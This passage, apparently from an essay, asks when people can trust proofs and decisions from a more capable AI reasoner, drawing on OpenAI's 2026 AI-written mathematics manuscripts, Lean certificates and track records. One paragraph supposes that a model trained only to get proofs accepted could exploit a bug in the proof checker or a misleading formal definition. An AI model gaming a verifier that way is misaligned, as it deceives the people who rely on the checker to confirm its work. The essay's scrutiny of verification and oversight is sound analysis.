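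Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that are only "calibrated", but they define calibration more strictly than usual. Whenever a system answers "halts" with some probability, that probability must be within 0.25 of the actual probability that the program halts. An ordinary program either halts on a given input or doesn't, so a system that ever answers "halts" must do so at least 75 per cent of the time if the program halts, and at most 25 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A forecaster whose 90 per cent predictions come true nine times in ten would normally count as calibrated, but could fail this test when the tenth doesn't come true. The theorem therefore does not rule out a machine that is usually right and that people trust to be usually right.

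### Proofs that nobody has understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many have formal versions in the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI warned that some of those without Lean versions could contain mistakes.

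The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version.

One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was "pretty sure" that it is a proof. Apparently, though, almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found unclear steps, irrelevant citations and a strange central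 recursive construction throughout the paper, and thought it impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component was for, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. This helped her read the proof, but an explanation by a model from the same company is weak evidence that the proof is right, since both models may make similar mistakes.

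A Lean certificate may not correspond to the proof in the paper. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the certificate supports the theorem but gives no reason to trust the written proof.

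The clearest case of acceptance without understanding came in November. OpenAI had announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post, objected that the announcement did not say exactly what "existence" meant. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the members had checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released.

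### The checker and the author

The physicists did not need to trust the model that wrote the proof. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim, the theorem is equally well supported whether a capable model or a random generator wrote the proof. Likewise, the parent program can check a particular proof from its offspring without any soundness schema. People can therefore use Lean-checked mathematics from a more capable reasoner without the kind of trust that Löb's theorem seems to forbid.

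People who use a proof checker to verify a more capable reasoner's proof still have to trust the checker and somebody's reading of the formal statement, as with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. A capable author may make both less reliable. People who use proof assistants mostly want a real proof, but a developer might train a model only to get proofs accepted, and such a model could find a bug in the checker or a misleading definition that no honest user would have come across.

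For results without a formal version, readers have to rely partly on the author's record, which is informative only if it includes the failures. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. In October, OpenAI published figures on the number of problems attempted. The 17 manuscripts it withdrew or revised within a day are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read most of the others by then.

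Readers also can't rely much on their sense of what is plausible. Aaronson lists a quantum computing result that is the opposite of what most experts expected, on a question he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. A surprising claim from a colleague is often a sign of a mistake, but surprise is weaker evidence of a mistake when the author may understand more than the reader.

Incentives provide some further support for trust. Publishing a false theorem damages the reputation of a mathematician or a company, but a company may also gain from the attention before anyone finds the error. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had asked laboratories to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. International Business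 Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the prompts.

### When nobody can check the effects

A successor that acts in the world can't always supply a proof of this kind. Its maker could ask it to prove that an action will have good effects, but someone would first have to define "good effects" formally, and a correct proof wouldn't help if the definition were wrong. Five physicists could compare a formal statement with a problem their field had studied for decades, but we have no comparable account of what a good future would be.

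Track records and incentives don't remove the need for checking, because both depend on it. A track record consists of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong, and a reputation suffers only when somebody discovers a mistake. The checks don't have to come before every action, so track records and incentives can support trust in a successor whose mistakes are discovered later and can be corrected. They give little support if the successor's maker could never tell a good outcome from a bad one, or could tell only after the damage was permanent.

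A successor's correct answers to questions that people can check are some evidence that it is also right about questions they can't check, provided it handles both in the same way. But total trust can be limited to a subject, as when someone trusts a weather service about rain but not about share prices. If the successor proved a thousand theorems correctly, its maker would be justified in trusting it about similar mathematics. To extend that trust to actions whose effects nobody can judge, the maker would need to understand how the successor chooses them, as Deep Blue's programmers understood its search.
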